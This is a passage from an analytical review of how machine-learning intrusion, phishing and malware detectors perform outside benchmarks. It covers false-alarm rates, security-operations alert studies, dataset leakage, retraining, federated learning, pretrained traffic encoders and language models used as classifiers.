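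The same type of model scored 100.00%, after rounding, on Edge-IIoTset, but it wrongly flagged 5 of 242,315 benign items. At 340 decisions a second, that comes to about 600 false alerts a day. Because five errors are too few for a precise estimate, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 1,400. Grouping repeated alerts from the same machine would reduce the number a person has to read, but we can't tell from the score by how much.

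## What is known about performance in real use?

Very little is publicly known about how well these detectors work in real use. The companies that run them on live traffic hold nearly all the evidence, and they mostly publish figures on how often a detector raised an alarm, such as Google's daily warnings, Cloudflare's share of malicious messages and Microsoft's billions of phishing emails. These figures don't include how often the alarms were right or how many attacks the detectors missed.

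Catillo and colleagues point out that large organizations can't easily share network data with researchers because of confidentiality. Even a bare flow record shows which computers talked to each other, and packet contents show much more.

Missed attacks are harder to count than false alarms because they give analysts no alert to check. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's systems and sort its alarms. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Asked whether the tools often miss attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral, which is about what I'd expect from people who have no way to know. Any recall figure from real use therefore covers only the attacks that somebody found by other means.

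The public evidence comes from tests on recorded real traffic, the alarm logs of security teams, and a classifier that sent its verdicts directly to people's browsers.

### Real packets with improvised labels

Alnahari and Ahmad (2025), in *How existing machine learning models for DDoS detection differ in performance*, ran a cloud server that offered no public service. They recorded its incoming traffic for 12 hours a day over 28 months, collecting more than 13 million records. They then trained a random forest on this traffic and on two laboratory datasets of denial-of-service attacks, CIC-DDoS2019 and BoT-IoT. On the laboratory data, it scored 99% on every measure, regardless of the ratio of attack to benign records. On the server's traffic, it was 92.5% accurate with equal numbers of attack and benign records.

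Alnahari and Ahmad trained a separate forest on each dataset, so their experiment shows only that their real traffic was harder to classify than the simulated traffic, not that a laboratory-trained model failed in the field.

The labels make even that comparison doubtful. Nobody knew which of the server's visitors were attacking it, so the researchers labeled records by request rate. They called records at one request per second benign and those at 70 or more attacks, and dropped everything in between, where the hard cases would be. The forest's score therefore measures how well it could reconstruct the request-rate rule from the other features. The server also offered no services, so it had no legitimate users. Its "benign" traffic was presumably slow scanning and stray probes, so the test can't measure how often the model would flag legitimate users.

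An early run with one million benign records and about 45,000 attacks scored 100% on every measure. A feature that revealed the request rate, and therefore the label, is a likelier cause than the class imbalance that Alnahari and Ahmad blamed. They suspected that the model mostly predicted the majority class, but a model that ignored attacks would have had a recall near zero.

The final results for the same mix are lower, at 98.6% accuracy, 98.4% precision and 84.8% recall. If the precision and recall described attacks alone, accuracy would be 99.3%, so they are probably averages over both classes. Recall for attacks alone would then be about 70%, meaning that the most accurate of the three models missed nearly a third of the attacks. With 200,000 benign records instead of a million, recall for attacks comes to about 80%.

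### Half a million phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test for phishing in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested seven systems that judge what a page looks like, a different kind of detector from the URL classifiers discussed so far. A typical system finds the logo in a screenshot and compares it with a reference list of brand logos. If the logo matches a bank's but the web address isn't the bank's, it flags the page as phishing. Some of the seven compare whole screenshots instead.

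The phishing pages came from an Anti-Phishing Working Group feed that listed 15.7 million addresses between July 2021 and July 2023. The researchers' crawler reached 6.1 million of them before they went offline. The researchers grouped similar screenshots, inspected the groups by hand, discarded error pages and kept at most 1,000 pages per group, which left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. The harmless pages were monthly archived copies of 100 popular websites, 2,500 in all. The researchers saved the phishing pages while they were live but ran the detectors later, on the saved copies.

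The table shows the share of pages that each system flagged with the original reference lists. "Known brands" are the 110 brands on those lists and account for 312,355 of the phishing pages. DynaPhish, which runs a paid web search for each page, was too expensive to run on the full set, so its figure comes from a sample of 4,190 pages.

| System | What it compares | Phishing flagged, known brands | Phishing flagged, all brands | Harmless pages flagged |
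|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logo, plus a check for a login form | 65.6% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 74.5% | 61.0% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logo | 81.3% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| DynaPhish | Logo, plus web search | not tested | 22.0% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | Screenshot against logos | 77.2% | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshot | 39.1% | 40.1% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshot | 30.6% | 29.5% | 26.4% |

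Ji and colleagues report an average performance loss of 20.7% compared with curated datasets. They don't explain how they calculated it, so I'd rely on the individual rates.

PhishZoo had the highest detection rate across all brands, but it is useless as a detector because it flagged harmless pages more often than phishing pages. When it flagged a page that imitated a known brand, it named the right brand only 13% of the time. A test on phishing pages alone would have shown 78% accuracy and missed the false alarms. EMD did barely better than guessing, flagging 30% of phishing pages and 26% of harmless ones.

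The logo systems are better, and much of their loss comes from outdated logos in the reference list. When the researchers added newer versions, Phishpedia's detection of known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Operators can do the same, but they have to keep updating the list. The drop from known brands to all brands is harder to fix, because the systems have no reference logo to compare against when a brand isn't on the list.

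PhishIntention raised no false alarms on harmless pages, but it missed about half of a sample of 4,190 phishing pages. It reports phishing only if a page seems to ask for login details, which helps it avoid false alarms, but about half of the sampled pages had no qualifying login form. DynaPhish missed more because it also discards a page if certain words appear in the titles that its web search returns, which happened for 44% of the sample.

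The two zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The 2,500 harmless pages are 25 monthly copies of the same 100 sites, and a detector that classifies a site correctly in March will probably do so in April. If the sites are treated as 100 independent trials, zero errors is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. In a browser, where phishing is very rare, a rate anywhere near that would make almost every warning false. All 100 sites were also among the thousand most popular on the web, and less popular ones, such as a local dentist's, might be harder to classify correctly.

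The phishing data also has gaps. The feed contains only reported pages. The researchers kept only groups with more than 20 similar screenshots, so a page built for a handful of targets would have been left out, and their cap of 1,000 reduced the weight of the most heavily copied designs. The percentages therefore describe a broad range of known phishing pages rather than what an average user runs into.

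Unlike the benchmark datasets for network intrusion, this collection includes pages from attackers who were trying to avoid detection. Ji and colleagues looked through 6,000 missed pages, 1,000 for each of six systems, and found many that differed from the imitated site in ways a hurried visitor would overlook. Some of these differences may not be deliberate. The logo was outdated in 19% of Phishpedia's misses, which could mean evasion or just an old copy of the page. The researchers then tested the effect directly by pairing the pages of 110 real brands with lookalike addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of these pages, and 53% after the researchers altered the logos.

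### Inside a working alarm queue

Security operations centres rarely share their logs, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. The alerts cover April 2018 to July 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and software began to handle some of them automatically in 2020. Hand-written rules produced the alerts, so the study describes the conditions a learned detector would have to work in but doesn't measure how one performs.

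About 0.01% of the alerts, some 11,600, were related to a successful attack, and these came from very few break-ins. In one, an intruder took over a database server in November 2021 and used it to attack outside machines. By my count, this incident set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all for login attempts that the server made against other machines after the break-in.

Yang and colleagues could also count some misses, because the centre writes a forensic report on every compromise it discovers. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 in the period. With so few cases, the true share might be anywhere from about a tenth to two thirds. The count also leaves out any compromise the centre never discovered.

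Most of the other alerts weren't mistakes in the usual sense. At least 27% recorded real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct even if the organization has decided to keep using it.

The correct label for network traffic can depend on information outside the traffic, which complicates the false-positive rates in research papers, where every record is either an attack or harmless. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a case from a European operations centre in which the company's own vulnerability scanner probed the network on schedule and set off 15 alerts from about 2,000 logged events in four hours. In CIC-IDS2017 the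 same behaviour would be a port scan and correctly labelled an attack, but in this company it is maintenance. Nothing in the traffic distinguishes the two, so the analyst has to look up the machine in the company's equipment register. A flow classifier without that register can't get both cases right, however good its training data.

Alahmadi and colleagues took their title from one such complaint. After the survey they interviewed 21 practitioners from seven operations centres, and one said that 99% of the alarms there were false positives that somebody still had to look at. The figure is one analyst's estimate, though people often quote it as a measurement, and the researchers concluded that it mostly referred to benign triggers. Of two survey respondents who described their own work, one found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and the other found 50 legitimate alerts in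 every 200.

The interviews also show why known false alarms persist. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which is a command for deleting a database table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team couldn't switch the rule off, because it might catch a real attack the next day. Staff at companies that monitor other firms' networks had another reason to forward doubtful alarms, since a missed attack could lead to a fine or make them look incompetent.

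Only two of the 20 people in the survey used tools based on machine learning. Interviewees explained that they distrusted vendors' claims, had no accreditation body to vouch for a model on government networks, lacked past data to train on and expected even more false alarms. One objected that people don't do the same things every day, so a tool that learns what is normal will keep raising alarms. The survey is at least four years old and most of the interviewees worked in Britain, so adoption may well be higher now.

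Security operations centres that use machine learning often apply it after the detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes tools that classify, rank or group alerts that other software has already raised. These tools can't recover an attack that triggered no alert, and the paper notes the criticism that they manage the flood of alerts without fixing the imprecise rules that cause it.

Security staff still complain about the volume of alerts. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey of several hundred security professionals who said that false positives were burning them out and letting real threats through. The survey agrees with the academic interviews, but I'd give it less weight because Vectra, the company behind it, sells detection tools.

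Analysts also make mistakes when they judge alarms. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own centre. The analysts decided correctly whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The cases were chosen to vary in difficulty, so 17% isn't the centre's usual error rate. Still, a company that trains a detector on its analysts' decisions will include some wrong ones, and these will be hard to find if the recorded reasons are wrong even more often.

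### Why so few learned detectors reached networks

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had built so many learning-based intrusion detectors while operators had deployed so few. Writing mainly about anomaly detectors for network traffic, they argued that finding intrusions differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, in ways that a better algorithm wouldn't remove.

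"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) mainly argues that learning algorithms are good at finding more of what they have already seen. A spam filter is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and only has to decide which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector is trained on normal traffic alone, so it has to treat everything unfamiliar as a possible attack. That works only if the training data cover all normal behaviour, which they never do on a real network.

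The argument has held up, and it also applies to supervised detectors, which tend to label unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. A detector trained only on normal traffic tends to flag harmless new activity, such as a new backup routine, as an attack.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, while a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. They used the term "semantic gap" for another problem, which is that the detector reports something unusual, but the operator needs to know what it means and whether it breaks the organization's rules. The benign triggers in the Illinois logs give a measure of this gap, and the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said they lost respect for alarms that came without an explanation.

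Sommer and Paxson complained in 2010 that researchers had hardly any suitable public data. Dozens of datasets now exist, but nearly all come from test networks with scripted attacks. In practice that may be worse than having no data, because a score of 99.7% on a dataset such as CIC-IDS2017 can lead researchers to believe a detector has been tested for real use when it hasn't.

Catillo and colleagues found in 2023 that academic detectors still see little or no use in production. One practical reason they give is that tuning a deep network to one dataset can take weeks or months of trial and error. A company would have to do that tuning for its own computer network, and perhaps again after that network changes.

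Sommer and Paxson accepted that machine learning can work in security, and they treated spam filtering as a success. They advised researchers to pick a narrow target and to understand why their detector works on it. Phishing detection has more in common with spam filtering than with network anomaly detection, and a learned phishing classifier was already in production when they wrote.

### Google's phishing classifier

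*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the system that Google had used since November 2008 to maintain its list of phishing pages. Firefox, Chrome and Safari checked addresses against that list. The system classified millions of pages a day and added those that scored high enough to the list without human review.

The model was an ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Whittaker and colleagues report that its false-positive rate was well below 0.1% and that it still recognized more than 90% of phishing pages several weeks after training. In the first half of 2009 it evaluated hundreds of millions of pages and listed 165,382 as phishing.

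At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 200 million harmless pages would have produced 200,000 false listings, more than the system listed altogether. The real rate must have been lower than that, and much lower if most of the listings were correct. Few academic detectors have been tested on enough harmless pages to measure a rate that small. Ji and colleagues' test used 2,500 harmless pages, so a single error would give a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

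The data is part of the explanation. Each day the system received about five million addresses from spam emails and a thousand reports from users. It retrained daily on around ten million examples from the previous three months, with Google's own published list as the labels. Whittaker and colleagues knew that the list contained errors, and the model tolerated them. They also recognised that a wrong listing could become a training example and produce more wrong listings. To break this loop, staff manually reviewed user-submitted pages and reported errors, which together made up less than 1% of the input.

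The classifier also used evidence that a URL dataset doesn't contain. It loaded each page in a real browser and recorded the text, the servers' locations and the networks that hosted them. Google (2010) described a site that claims to be an American bank but runs from a home internet connection in another country. The classifier also used PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing on the web, and the share of email from the page's domain that was spam. Google found that almost all phishing pages sat on domains that sent almost nothing but spam. An attacker can rewrite a URL in seconds but needs longer to give a domain a history of ordinary email.

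Whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on who runs the detector. Some of these features might count as shortcuts in a benchmark because they rely on another system's assessment of the site. Google could legitimately use them because that assessment was available for every page its system checked, at the time of the decision.

Before any of this, the system dropped addresses on a hand-made list of 2,778 sites, such as `citibank.com` and `cnn.com`. Listed sites had to have heavy traffic and could not host pages written by users, since those pages could be phishing. The list prevented the most embarrassing errors and reduced the workload. The designers then set the threshold to favour precision because they reasoned that users who see false warnings learn to ignore warnings.

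All of these results come from Google itself, and like every recall figure from real use, they depend on imperfect labels. The labels came from a list that the classifier itself had largely produced, so "more than 90%" measures agreement with that list. A phishing page that never appeared in Gmail's spam or a user's report wasn't counted. The web was also simpler in 2009, with less of the cloaking that now hides phishing pages from automated visitors.

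Google's phishing classifier published verdicts to over a hundred million users without human review, and its false alarms were rare enough for that to be tolerable. Most laboratory detectors have not done this. A security team that tried the same approach for network intrusions would have far too few examples to learn from. Google's classifier listed more than 165,000 phishing pages in six months, while a supercomputing centre in Illinois confirmed 11 break-ins in four years.

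## Do retraining, pooled data or large language models close the gap?

Retraining, pooled data and large language models each recover some of the lost performance in experiments. Most of those experiments test the improved detector on data from the same sources used to improve it, so they give little evidence about how it would perform on a new network or on next year's malware.

### Pooling data from several networks

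If a detector fails because its training data came from one network, an obvious remedy is to train it on data from several. The datasets must then share a common set of features, but each was created with its own. Sarhan and colleagues therefore recomputed the flows of several public datasets in one version of NetFlow, a widely used format for summarizing traffic.

Two networks can record the same activity differently even when a shared format gives the columns the same meaning. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe two organizations that each send the same 100 MB file between two of their own machines. At 100 megabits per second the transfer takes 8 seconds, and at 1 megabit per second it takes 800. Even if both transfers take 8 seconds, one organization's software records eight flows where the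 other's records one if it cuts every flow off after a second.

Cantone and colleagues review several studies that used the shared format. In one, by Popoola and colleagues, a model trained on TON_IoT alone had an F1 score of 94.9% there, 79.0% on UNSW-NB15, 62.8% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 29.2% on BoT-IoT. Training on all four datasets raised the scores considerably. In another, models trained on UNSW-NB15 averaged 87.9% on BoT-IoT, while models trained on BoT-IoT averaged 9.4% on UNSW-NB15. Merging the two datasets brought the average to 95.6%. (BoT-IoT is almost entirely attack traffic, so a model that flags nearly everything would do well there and badly on UNSW-NB15. That may explain much of the asymmetry.)

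In all of these studies, the pool included the networks used for testing. Cantone and colleagues point out that nobody tested the resulting models on a dataset from outside the pool. The merged phishing dataset of Mia and colleagues had the same weakness. Campos found that the shared-format files put all flows into a single table without time boundaries. Researchers can't hold out whole campaigns from such a table, so the scores may also benefit from near-copies of test flows in the training data.

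### Sharing a model instead of the traffic

Most organizations won't pool their traffic. With federated learning, each participant instead trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the updated weights, which a server combines into one model. In the experiment that merged UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT, the federated version averaged an F1 of 91.1%, about four and a half points lower than training on the merged data.

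Federated training helps participants detect attacks they have never recorded. *PROTEAN* (2025) describes a participant whose data lacked four attack classes, including reconnaissance and tampering. A model trained only on that participant's data necessarily scored 0% on all four. Sharing knowledge let participants detect attacks missing from their own data. But each participant held a slice of the same dataset, so the missing attacks came from the same testbed.

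*Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports separate scores on a participant's own traffic and on other participants' traffic. With eight classes, its method had an F1 of 96.5% on other participants' traffic. A model trained on only one participant's data already reached 95.3%, with an MCC of 0.946. By comparison, the average MCC was 0.27 when Cantone and colleagues tested models on datasets they weren't trained on. Participants whose detectors reach 0.946 on each other's traffic without sharing can't be much like separate networks, so the test leaves little room for the method to improve transfer.

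Gains can also be in detecting other attacks on the same network. *Adaptive and Proximal Federated Optimization for Transferable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a federated detector with 31 "transferable pairs" on CIC-IDS2017, against 17 for a centralized model and 2 for ordinary federated training. A pair presumably means that a model trained on one attack detects another. That would help against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't show that the detector works on other networks. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) reports that a detector trained on resampled and time-averaged data also transfers between datasets, which is closer to the test an operator needs.

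### Borrowing other people's attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a cheaper way to pool data. An organization usually has plenty of harmless traffic but hardly any recorded attacks, so it combines its own harmless traffic with attacks from public datasets. Their framework, XeNIDS, trains one random forest for each attack type.

Researchers tested pooled data in a simulation with six datasets. Detectors trained on CTU13, a dataset of botnet traffic, had an F1 score of about 99% on attacks from that dataset. The score fell by about 20 points on botnet attacks from other datasets, and to 38% on denial-of-service attacks. After the researchers added detectors trained on attacks from the other datasets, F1 returned to 99%, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.1%.

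The test attacks came from the same datasets as the borrowed training attacks, in a random 80/20 split, so the 99% score has all the problems of a same-dataset test. Borrowing attacks also adds a new problem, because the harmless flows come from one network and the attacks from another. As with phishing URLs, a model can score very well by telling the two sources apart.

To examine this risk, Apruzzese and colleagues compared the features that mattered most to four detectors of the same botnet, Rbot, each trained with a different network's harmless traffic. These features mostly differed between detectors, and the researchers say they can't rule out that some network artefacts remain. They suggest that the network's owner infect its own machines with the borrowed malware and check whether the detector detects it. They couldn't do this themselves, partly because Rbot's control servers no longer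 exist.

The evaluation also sends each attack to the detector trained on that type. An operator doesn't know the type in advance and would have to run every detector on every flow. If 46 detectors each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless flows independently, about 4.5% of harmless flows would set off at least one alarm.

### Learning from a little local data

An operator who can label some traffic on the new network can use it to update the model. Hakim and colleagues tried this after the four small models they had trained on the Edge-IIoTset testbed failed on Gotham. They set aside half of the Gotham sample for testing and drew increasing numbers of labelled records from the other half, from 592 to 14,805.

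| Model | F1 with no local data | Best F1 after updating | F1 with 14,805 local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | 0.638, with 14,805 records | 0.638 |
| Recurrent neural network | about 0.28 | 0.585, with 2,961 records | 0.429 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.264 | 0.289, with 14,805 records | 0.289 |
| Convolutional neural network | about 0.19 | no gain | no gain |

The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 local records. The researchers retrained it on the local records together with its original training set of about 210,000, so local data remained a small minority throughout. They updated the neural networks on the new records alone, so differences among the four kinds of model may partly reflect how each was updated. The comparison also lacks a tree trained only on the Gotham records, which would show whether the old data helped.

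More labels might not have raised the scores much further. Each record has four yes-or-no flags and three fields with four categories each, so at most 1,024 different records are possible. If an attack and a harmless connection produce the same record, more labels cannot help a model tell them apart. All four models reached 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, so it had few such collisions.

Labelling also takes time. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label about 80 malware samples a day. At that pace, 2,961 records would take 37 working days and 14,805 would take 185. Network traffic can be labelled faster, because an analyst who identifies one port scan can label thousands of its flows at once. But then the sample contains only a few attacks, and the model may learn those particular runs. This problem wouldn't show up in the Gotham test, because the labelled records and the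 test records came from the same recording. The largest sample also had roughly 1,500 attack records, about a tenth of its total, whereas a company that has never been attacked has none to label.

### Retraining over time

Retraining suits phishing and malware detectors better than network detectors, since new labelled examples of phishing and malware arrive every day. Google's phishing classifier, which retrained daily, is the best public evidence that retraining works at scale. Campos is more doubtful about retraining network detectors, because it needs labelled data, adds work and helps little if the new datasets are as narrow as the old ones.

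When a team can't label everything, it can use active learning, in which the model selects the items whose labels should improve it most, often those with the least certain predictions. Given 10,000 new files and time to label 100, the team would check the 100 with scores closest to the threshold. This method can miss malware that the model confidently misclassifies, such as a file from an unfamiliar family that scores far below the threshold.

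A model can also label new data itself and train on its own confident answers, known as pseudo-labels. This requires no manual labeling, but the model may reinforce its own mistakes, which Google's manual reviews were meant to prevent.

*Moirae* tests an Android detector of each kind, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. DroidEvolver, which uses pseudo-labels, fell from an F1 of 91.7% on apps from 2017 to 60.2% on apps from 2021. CL-Malware, the baseline mentioned earlier, combines active learning with continual updates, and its accuracy had dropped to 61.5% by 2021. But it appears to have received no labels after 2016, so the result shows how it ages without the updates it was designed for and is not evidence that retraining fails.

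### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

A detector can also flag items unlike anything it was trained on and leave the decision to a person. Fernando and Komninos built such a system for phishing URLs. It works alongside any classifier and measures how typical each URL is of the class the classifier assigned.

When the classifier labels an item as phishing, the system divides the item's average distance from phishing examples by its average distance from benign ones, so a low ratio means the item resembles known phishing. It also calculates a weight by dividing the classifier's probability by the average probability of its past wrong phishing verdicts. The weight is above 1 when the item's probability is higher than that average. The item's score is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the weight. Drift is the difference between this score and the average score for correct phishing verdicts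 in training.

Suppose an item is 3 units from phishing examples and 6 from benign ones, a ratio of 0.5. The classifier gives it a phishing probability of 0.9, and its wrong phishing verdicts averaged 0.6, so the weight is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The score is ln(0.5/1.5), about −1.1. If correct verdicts had an average score of −1.5, the drift is the difference, 0.4. If the expected drift, estimated from a separate calibration set, were 0.2, the item would have twice that and count as abnormal. A few abnormal items need no action, but many suggest that the model needs retraining. A still larger drift suggests that the verdict is wrong.

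These methods can flag changed inputs without new labels, but they can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. Phishing pages behind CAPTCHAs, for example, look more like the legitimate pages in older training data, so a measure of unfamiliarity would score them as less suspicious. Abstaining on doubtful cases also gives analysts more work, and an operations centre that already receives tens of thousands of alerts a day has little time for it.

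### One model per attack type

A single classifier that has to name many kinds of attack tends to miss the rare or confusing ones, so Campos also tried the specialist models described earlier. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall for distributed denial of service rose from 0.2% with one general model to 68.4% with the specialists, and recall for infiltration rose from 18.1% to 58.7%.

The first gain probably overstates how many more floods an operator would notice. In the 0.2% figure, a flood counts as missed even if the general model labelled it as another kind of attack, such as ordinary denial of service, which would still raise an alarm.

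The specialist's precision was 50.3%. Going by the number of flows in the dataset, that means about 860,000 correct alarms and nearly as many wrong ones. An analyst might not mind the wrong ones if they were all other attacks. But if they were all benign, the specialist flagged 43% of the benign flows in the test. Campos had cut the benign flows from 13.5 million to 2 million, and with the original number, the same false-alarm rate would lower precision to about 13%.

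Specialist models let an operator attach a response to each alarm, such as locking an account after password guessing or limiting traffic during a flood. But every added model brings its own false alarms, and two specialists can disagree about the same flow. Campos tested them one at a time, so how well they work together is still unknown. Specialists address confusion between attack types within one dataset, and the experiments give no reason to expect them to transfer better to another.

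### Traffic models pretrained without labels

Because labelled traffic is scarce and unlabelled traffic is plentiful, several research groups have borrowed a training method from language models. They hide some of the bytes in recorded packets and train a large neural network, called an encoder, to fill them in. They then fine-tune the encoder on a smaller labelled dataset. Most tests measure how well it identifies the application or website behind an encrypted connection. This task differs from detecting attacks, but the inputs and the evaluation problems are much the same.

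Published accuracies for these pretrained encoders reach 98%. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) retested them on a task with 120 websites. Most earlier studies had assigned packets to training and test sets at random, so packets from one connection landed in both. When Zhao and colleagues kept each connection in a single set, accuracy barely reached 40%. It dropped below 30% when they also froze the encoder, so that only a small classifier on top could learn from the labels. This suggests that pretraining had taught the encoders little, and that the high accuracies came mostly from shortcuts learned during fine-tuning.

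They also built an encoder, Pcap-Encoder, that reads packet headers and ignores encrypted content. It still performed well, but simple models with hand-made features did as well or better with far less computation. *ProtoTab* (2026) likewise reports that representative models lose more than 20 points once researchers control for leakage and identifying fields.

In November 2026, Liu, Mao and colleagues replied with *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, which kept the stricter split and also hid the addresses and ports. Leaving those fields in raised the macro-F1 of an older encoder, ET-BERT, from 60.0% to 85.2%.

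The paper that introduced the AlignTraffic encoder found that properly encrypted bytes are close to random, so a model can't learn to predict them. The useful signal is in the parts that stay readable, mainly the server's opening message. Scrambling the content of the first recorded packet cut AlignTraffic's accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while scrambling the other four packets cut it only to 89.0%. AlignTraffic therefore learns from single bytes and their neighbours. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of the best simple model.

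| Task | Simple model | AlignTraffic |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and apps on a Chinese network, from five packets | 58.5% | 89.2% |
| Apps on a direct connection, from five packets | 69.1% | 83.9% |
| Apps on a direct connection, from one packet | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Apps behind a VPN, from one packet | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Websites and apps on a Chinese network, from one packet | 63.7% | 25.0% |
| Apps behind Tor, from one packet | 3.2% | 25.8% |

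The main gain the paper reports, 6 to 31 points, covers the first four rows. In the fifth row, AlignTraffic lost by 39 points because most single packets there contain only encrypted data. Both approaches fail on Tor, which wraps traffic in extra layers of encryption.

AlignTraffic's results are good evidence that pretraining can help, and they include a real transfer test. The researchers trained on traffic from one region and tested on traffic from Beijing and Xi'an without retraining. AlignTraffic scored 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, but what the paper calls an industrial baseline also scored 95.4% and 84.0%. Most of the transfer was therefore due to the task rather than to AlignTraffic. A server's opening message probably looks much the same from either city, whereas an attack flow depends on the tool, its settings and the network.

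AlignTraffic has 396 million parameters and takes 63 milliseconds per inference, 3.6 times as long as ET-BERT. It would process about 16 flows a second if it handled them one at a time, while the industrial testbed mentioned earlier produced 340 a second.

Hiding identifying fields only works for shortcuts that researchers know about. *ShortcutCatcher*, by Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, automates the search for shortcuts by comparing how a model behaves on its training data and on a separate verification dataset. The verification data must not contain the same shortcut, so it should come from a different source.

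### Language models that read URLs

A general-purpose language model can classify a link without being trained on a phishing dataset, so it can't have fitted the dataset's quirks in the usual way. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, gave three models 10,000 URLs from PhiUSIIL, half of them phishing. Each model classified them once with only an instruction and once after seeing six labelled examples. The table gives their error rates, calculated from the published counts and scores.

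| Model | Phishing missed, no examples | Legitimate flagged, no examples | Phishing missed, six examples | Legitimate flagged, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.2% | 12.7% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Grok 3 | 19.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 6.9% |

The language models' accuracy on PhiUSIIL was 88% to 89% without examples and 91% to 94% with six, well below the 99.24% of Emmanuel and Oghie's small trained network on the same dataset. The trained network has an advantage because it learned what PhiUSIIL's legitimate URLs look like. The six examples also come from PhiUSIIL, so they may give the language models a little of the same advantage.

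Grok 3's accuracy rose most with the examples, from 89.1% to 94.1%, but its false-positive rate more than doubled. If one URL in a thousand were phishing, its precision would fall from 3.0% to 1.4%, so the more accurate version would be worse for use in a browser.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also ran tests in which 1% of the URLs were phishing, and reported precision between 0.54 and 0.64. These figures average the two classes, and precision for legitimate URLs is almost 1 when nearly all URLs are legitimate. Precision for phishing alone was therefore about 0.07 to 0.28. Each test had ten phishing URLs, so the figures are rough.

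All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Phishing studies lag behind model releases, and Dalton and colleagues' PhreshPhish comparison likewise used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but any model is limited in what it can infer from a URL alone, because a hacked website can host a fake login page at an ordinary link.

### Language models that watch apps run

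Moirae gives language models much more information, and it uses models from 2026. It runs each Android app in an emulator for two minutes and records the screen, the interface elements and the calls to system functions. It matches each tap or event with the calls that followed it. Sending a text message, for example, is normal in a messaging app but suspicious right after a misleading pop-up. One agent examines the screenshots, another the interface elements and a third the calls, and a fourth weighs their reports.

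The idea behind Moirae is that malware's aims change more slowly than its code. Its accuracy held roughly steady on apps from 2017 to 2021 and was about 90.7% in the last year, far above CL-Malware's. Its recall had fallen to about 77% by then, which the paper attributes to malicious behaviour that never started during the run.

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable because the tests appear to contain different shares of malware. Overall accuracy, precision and recall for 2017 to 2021 imply that about half of CL-Malware's test apps were malicious, compared with about a quarter of Moirae's. On a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, Moirae would have been about 87% accurate over the five years, compared with CL-Malware's 84.9%. Moirae's advantage in 2021 would still be large. If a quarter of that year's apps were malicious, its accuracy on a balanced test would be about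 86%.

On another dataset, CICMalDroid 2020, the test sets do match, and Moirae scored 90.1% against 84.8%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 310 apps, so the difference is about 16 apps. Moirae's 90.1% is also the best result from eight combinations of language models tried on that dataset, and the others scored between 78% and 89%.

A more basic problem is that the language models may have been trained on information about the test malware. Every app in these tests dates from 2021 or earlier, and the models were trained years later on text that probably includes security companies' reports on the same malware families. CL-Malware, by contrast, had to classify apps newer than its training data. Moirae's steady accuracy across the five years could mean that it resists ageing, or that its language model was trained on descriptions of each year's malware.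 *Moirae* doesn't test for the second possibility.

Memory may not be the whole explanation, because the agents see behaviour instead of file fingerprints, and the system-call records leave out functions that the app's own developers wrote, which might identify a malware family. But screenshots can show an app's name, or the wording of a ransom note that a researcher once published. Memory could also help explain the phishing results, because most PhiUSIIL URLs date from 2023 and the dataset has been public since 2024. Testing models on samples from after their training ended would help show how much memory contributes.

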